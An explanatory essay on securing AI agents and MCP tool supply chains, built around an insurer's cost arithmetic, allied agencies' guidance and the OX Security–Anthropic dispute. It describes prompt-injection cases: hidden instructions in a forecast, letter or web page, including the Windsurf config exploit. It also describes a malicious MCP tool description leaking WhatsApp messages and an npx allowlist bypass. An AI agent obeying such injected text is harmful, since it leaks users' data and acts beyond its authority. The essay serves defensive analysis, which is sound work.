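On 1 May 2026 the US cyber agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents and to deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. They also recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and regularly verifying that these are secure.

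A component may not need much evidence to get onto such a list. The agencies ask organisations to verify that outside components come from trusted sources and are up to date. A TanStack package installed on the evening of 11 May would have met both conditions.

Other parts of the guidance follow the proportionate policy, recommending that several agents agree before a moderate-stakes action and that a person also approve a high-stakes one. The closing advice is closer to containment. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. They say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

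In their guidance, the agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out using an agent in the insurer's case, regardless of the result of any check, because a letter about a psychiatric admission is plainly sensitive. The agencies probably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks anyway, since they also give advice on high-impact actions.

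The NSA, one of the six, published separate guidance on MCP the same month. Most of its advice is about matching controls to risk and limiting the damage a component can do. The agency urges caution with dynamic discovery, in which an agent finds new tools while it works, unless there are checks on origin or authorisation. It also suggests sorting tools into zones by the sensitivity of their data, with tighter access to tools that handle health records than to weather tools. For private data, it prefers a server on the organisation's own machines. It says that nobody should implicitly trust a component's output, even if the component has passed vetting.

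RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends the three measures in its title between a model, its tools and its retriever, the program that fetches documents for it. It also recommends "zero trust", under which no program is trusted just because it is inside the organisation's network. RAND takes its main principles from a software consultancy and its methods for checking models from a company that sells data-loss protection, and much of the page is a list of commercial products. The page is a reasonable checklist, but it gives little evidence that the measures work and no rule for which components to refuse.

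None of the three documents estimates how much any measure reduces the risk, which the insurer would need to know to choose between the policies.

### A two-dollar translation

The choice depends on that estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sending a letter to the translation tool is worth $2 to the insurer and a leak would cost it $50,000. The expected loss is the probability of a leak times $50,000.

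Suppose an insurer gains $2 by sending a letter to a tool and loses $50,000 if the tool leaks it. If an unverified tool leaks 1 letter in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 per letter and the insurer should refuse to use it. If verification lowers the probability to 1 in 50,000, the expected loss falls to $1 and the insurer should send the letter. The insurer breaks even at 1 in 25,000.

Verification is therefore worth at most $1 a letter here, because without it the insurer would refuse the component and gain nothing. Checking a signature costs far less than that. A test marked by medical translators might cost $20,000, which would take at least 20,000 letters to recover.

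Now suppose the agent looks up the weather in Lisbon on the day of an accident, and a leak of that query would cost $1. Verification would reduce the expected loss per query from 0.01 cents to 0.002 cents, saving $80 over a million queries.

Nobody has measured these probabilities well, and fairly small errors in them reverse the decision about the letter. If the unverified tool really leaks 1 letter in 30,000, the expected loss is $1.67 and the insurer can skip the check. If verification lowers the probability only to 1 in 20,000, the expected loss is $2.50 and the insurer should refuse even a verified tool. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 25,000, the insurer would have to send about 75,000 letters without a leak and be sure of noticing any leak.

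The available surveys don't help much. TechInformed cites one in which 65 per cent of enterprises reported an incident involving AI agents in the previous 12 months. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey. The figure is also a share of companies rather than calls, so it can't be converted into a probability per letter.

The average loss per letter can also mislead because leaks tend to happen all at once. A malicious tool may well copy every letter it receives, rather than one in 10,000 at random. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the tool is malicious, and the insurer sends it 10,000 letters, the average loss is still $5 a letter, but the actual loss is either nothing or $500 million. A company that couldn't survive losing $500 million has good reason to be stricter than the average suggests, or to limit how many letters any one tool receives.

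The weather query is much safer, because even if the real probability is a hundred times higher than assumed, the expected loss is only a cent.

### When a harmless tool can reach everything

That conclusion assumes that the weather tool can leak only the query. If the agent that reads the forecast can also open claimants' files, a sentence hidden in the forecast might cause it to send one out. The cost of a failure is then $50,000 again. The insurer therefore has to judge the stakes by both what the agent sends and what it can access.

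The six agencies give a fictional example of this. A company lets an agent handle purchasing, with broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for reading WhatsApp messages and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the agent's client to expose messages from the trusted server without the user's approval. The description was harmless at installation and changed after the second use. Verifying the WhatsApp server would not have prevented this, because that server was genuine.

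The usual precaution is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task needs. For the knee claim, the agent could have a credential that opens only one claimant's file, expires within an hour and can't approve payments. If the English translation contained a request for another claimant's records, the agent couldn't fetch them.

The insurer can also sandbox tools that run on its own machines, which means the operating system limits each tool to certain files and network addresses. A date converter needs neither the claims database nor the internet, so the sandbox can block access to both. The NSA also suggests sending outgoing connections through a proxy, a program that blocks any destination not on an approved list.

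Separate zones keep a bad tool away from valuable data. One agent could look up the weather without access to claims, then pass a temperature and a rainfall figure to the claims agent. If software accepts only numbers in those two fields, a hidden instruction cannot reach the claims agent through them.

A translated letter is harder to treat as untrusted because it has to arrive as text. The insurer could have a model without tools copy the diagnosis, procedure and dates into a form, which software would check before the claims agent saw it. Hidden instructions could still corrupt the form, but they couldn't directly make that model send an email. The NSA recommends checking each output's length and scanning it for forbidden words. An attacker can rephrase an instruction to avoid those words, so these filters are a weaker defence than removing the tools.

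Containment can fail if it restricts only which services a component can connect to. The fake Postmark server sent its blind copies through the same email service as the genuine messages, so a proxy that allowed connections only to that service would have let the copies through. A rule that compared each email's recipients with those the user had chosen would have caught them.

### Substitutes and complements

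In the calculation, verification lowers the probability of a leak, while containment mostly lowers its cost. Suppose the insurer's software removes the claimant's name and the psychiatric history before sending the letter, and this reduces the cost of a leak to $5,000:

| What the insurer does | Probability of a leak | Cost of a leak | Expected loss | Gain from a $2 translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
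| Nothing | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $5.00 | −$3.00 |
| Verifies the tool | 1 in 50,000 | $50,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Removes sensitive details | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Does both | 1 in 50,000 | $5,000 | $0.10 | $1.90 |

Removing the sensitive details lowers the value of verification from $1 to 40 cents a letter. Removal therefore partly substitutes for verification, and an insurer that can do it doesn't need much evidence about the tool. However, if the claims handler needs the psychiatric history in English, the shortened letter is worth less than $2, and possibly nothing.

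For other harms, verification and isolation complement each other, because each stops things that the other misses. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing verification and failed isolation as separate categories of threat.

| Harm | Verification | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor offers a tool in the company's name | Stops it, if the agent knows the right key | Limits what the impostor can reach |
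| The supplier switches to a worse model | Can stop it, with hardware attestation | Doesn't stop it |
| The supplier keeps a copy of the letter | Can stop it, if somebody has reviewed the attested software | Can't help once the letter has left |
| Instructions hidden in a letter mislead the approved model | Doesn't stop it | Limits what the agent can do next |
| An approved tool has an undiscovered flaw | Doesn't stop it | Limits the damage |

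The insurer should insist on verification mainly for components that have to see sensitive data, such as the translator. For the date converter and the weather tool, it would do better to focus on keeping them away from claimants' files. The translator needs containment too, because even a genuine, tested tool can return a letter containing hidden instructions.

### Small developers

Strict verification could shut out good tools made by people with little money. If a test costs $20,000, a company that translates a million letters a year pays 2 cents a letter, while a volunteer whose tool translates 1,000 pays $20 a letter. Agents that refused untested tools would then favour large suppliers, even where the volunteer's tool was better.

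The history of web certificates suggests that whether agents should refuse components they cannot verify depends on the price of certification. Most web certificates used to cost money, and many small websites did without them. In 2015 the non-profit authority Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. By its own figures, the share of web pages loaded over encrypted connections rose from 58 per cent in June 2017 to 81 per cent in February 2020. Browsers had also begun to label unencrypted pages as insecure, so free certificates don't explain the whole increase. But browsers could put much more pressure on website owners once they could comply for free.

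Signing a model through Sigstore is free, and so are build records on GitHub for open-source projects. An operator can reasonably ask even a hobbyist for both. A marked test will always cost money, but the customers who need it could share the cost. If an insurers' association tested the volunteer's tool once for 50 members, each would pay $400.

### Who controls the list

Whoever decides which components count as verified can also use that position against competitors, as has happened with app stores. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. If most agents refused tools that weren't in one company's registry, that company would have similar power over toolmakers.

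Model providers could gain this power without running a registry. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, from Asimov's Addendum, describes how a provider could move the MCP client from developers' computers to its own servers, then promote its own tools as faster and easier to connect. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, according to Tom's Hardware. The donation should make it harder for one company to control the protocol, although heise online's *Anthropic donates MCP* argues that it was not entirely selfless. A provider could still run the client on its own servers.

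The best protection is for operators to keep their own lists and accept several certifiers. The NSA says an organisation can use the MCP Registry service to enrol servers for internal use. A large insurer could do that, but a small firm would probably copy somebody else's list, so a few popular lists might still determine which tools succeed.

Dependence on a few certifiers also makes their failures worse. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to spy on Google users in Iran, whose browsers would normally have accepted the connection as secure. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the Dutch government, which used them for its websites, had to replace them quickly.

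DigiNotar is also an example of false assurance, since people may disclose more over a connection marked as secure. A claims handler who sees "verified" beside the translation tool might stop reading the translations carefully. Showing the certificate's list of untested uses next to that word would help. The insurer should also keep the same limits on the agent's access after a tool passes verification.

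### Refusals that people ignore

Refusing a tool doesn't guarantee that the letter stays inside the company. The handler still has a claim to settle and might paste the letter into a free translation website. Suppose this happens with 1 refused letter in 10, and the website leaks 1 letter in 1,000. The expected loss is $50 per pasted letter, or $5 per refused letter. The insurer would have had the same expected loss if the agent had sent the letters to the unverified tool, and refusing also forgoes the $2 benefit on each letter that stays untranslated.

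People also override warnings when they can. In their 2013 field study *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through 70 per cent of warnings about a website's certificate, compared with 33 per cent for Firefox users. The gap suggests the design of a warning matters, though the two browsers may also attract different people.

False alarms probably make this worse. If the insurer's check refuses 200 connections out of 10,000 and only 2 of those 200 are malicious, 99 per cent of its refusals block a harmless tool. A handler who has overridden 50 refusals without any trouble is unlikely to examine the next one closely. A strict policy will produce many false alarms while few suppliers offer good evidence.

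The six agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. They also recommend human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, and their examples include outgoing network connections. But people asked to approve every connection would soon do so out of habit. The insurer could reserve approvals for sensitive data, require a second person for any override, and limit each override to one letter. It should also give the handler an alternative, such as sending a shortened letter or having a human translate it by the next day.

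Refusals therefore work best when they are rare and there is an easy alternative. This favours the proportionate policy over the strict one, except for data so sensitive that the insurer is willing to pay for the alternative every time.

### The dispute over MCP's default behaviour

The insurer could do all of this well and still depend on others' choices. In 2026, the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about how much of the work a protocol's developers should do.

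An MCP client can start a server on the same computer by running a command from a configuration file, then communicate with it through standard input and output ("stdio"). The official development kits run whatever command the file contains. If the command doesn't start a server, the client reports an error only after the command has run.

This is safe as long as the developer writes the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that some products let users or strangers supply it, and that the company ran commands on six live platforms. One vulnerable product was LangFlow, an IBM-owned program for building AI workflows. An attacker could take over a copy without logging in, and OX Security found more than 915 copies reachable from the internet. The company estimates that up to 200,000 installations of MCP software are vulnerable.

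Anthropic declined to change the design. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes the company's reply that this was not a valid vulnerability, because the user has to explicitly permit the change to the configuration file. LangChain, whose software uses Anthropic's code, also called the behaviour expected. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains, for a related case, that a malicious local server can already run any code because somebody has started it. According to the policy, the stdio connection "is not a sandbox", and whoever deploys the server at reduced privilege is responsible for isolating it.

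OX replied that developers are not security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix the same problem. It asked Anthropic to have developers list the permitted commands in advance, or to make them switch on a clearly labelled unsafe mode before the kit would run anything else. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* says OX also wanted marketplaces to require security manifests signed by verified developers.

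Anthropic has a point that software that starts programs has to run commands, and that a developer who lets a stranger write those commands has made a serious error. But Anthropic also relies on applications asking for permission, and an application can fail to ask. OX demonstrated a flaw in Windsurf, a code editor, that let hidden instructions on a web page make the editor's agent add a malicious command to the configuration, which then ran without any further action by the user.

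OX's case for safer defaults is stronger than some of its proposed fixes. Flowise, another program for building agents, already allowed only certain commands. OX bypassed this in one step by using an allowed command, npx, with an option that makes it run any other command. A list of permitted programs in the official kits would have the same weakness unless it also restricted the programs' options. Signed manifests wouldn't have protected LangFlow either, because an attacker doesn't need to publish a server to exploit it.

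The labelled unsafe mode seems the most useful of OX's ideas. An honest developer would only have to add one line of code, and a reviewer could easily spot the risky choice. Some developers would copy the line from a tutorial without thinking, so it wouldn't protect everyone. It could also break existing software that depends on the current behaviour. OX sells a product that detects this problem, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but its demonstrations on live systems are good evidence that many developers had missed it.

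### Dividing the work

Each party can do some things that the others can't:

| Party | What it is best placed to do | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Component maker | Sign releases, publish build records and fix flaws | What data each customer will send |
| Registry | Check who controls a name and remove malicious entries | Whether a tool suits a customer's task |
| Protocol maintainer | Set safe defaults for every developer at once | How each operator will set up its agent |
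| Agent's operator | Decide what data may leave and what the agent can reach | What happens inside a supplier's servers |

The operator, in this case the insurer, has to make the final decision, because only it knows that this letter mentions a psychiatric admission. Within a company, Thoughtworks puts the main responsibility on the team that uses a tool, and says that approval from a central security department doesn't remove that responsibility. The six agencies similarly tell organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

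Leaving everything to the operator would be unfair, though. A registry can catch a malicious entry once for all its users, but most of the marketplaces that OX tested accepted the one it submitted. OX advises people to install servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's official registry, which is sensible but assumes that users know which registries check their entries. A dental practice with four staff can't review a server's code or maintain its own list of approved tools. It will probably run whatever the registry offers with the default settings, so its protection depends mostly on the registry and on whoever chose those settings.
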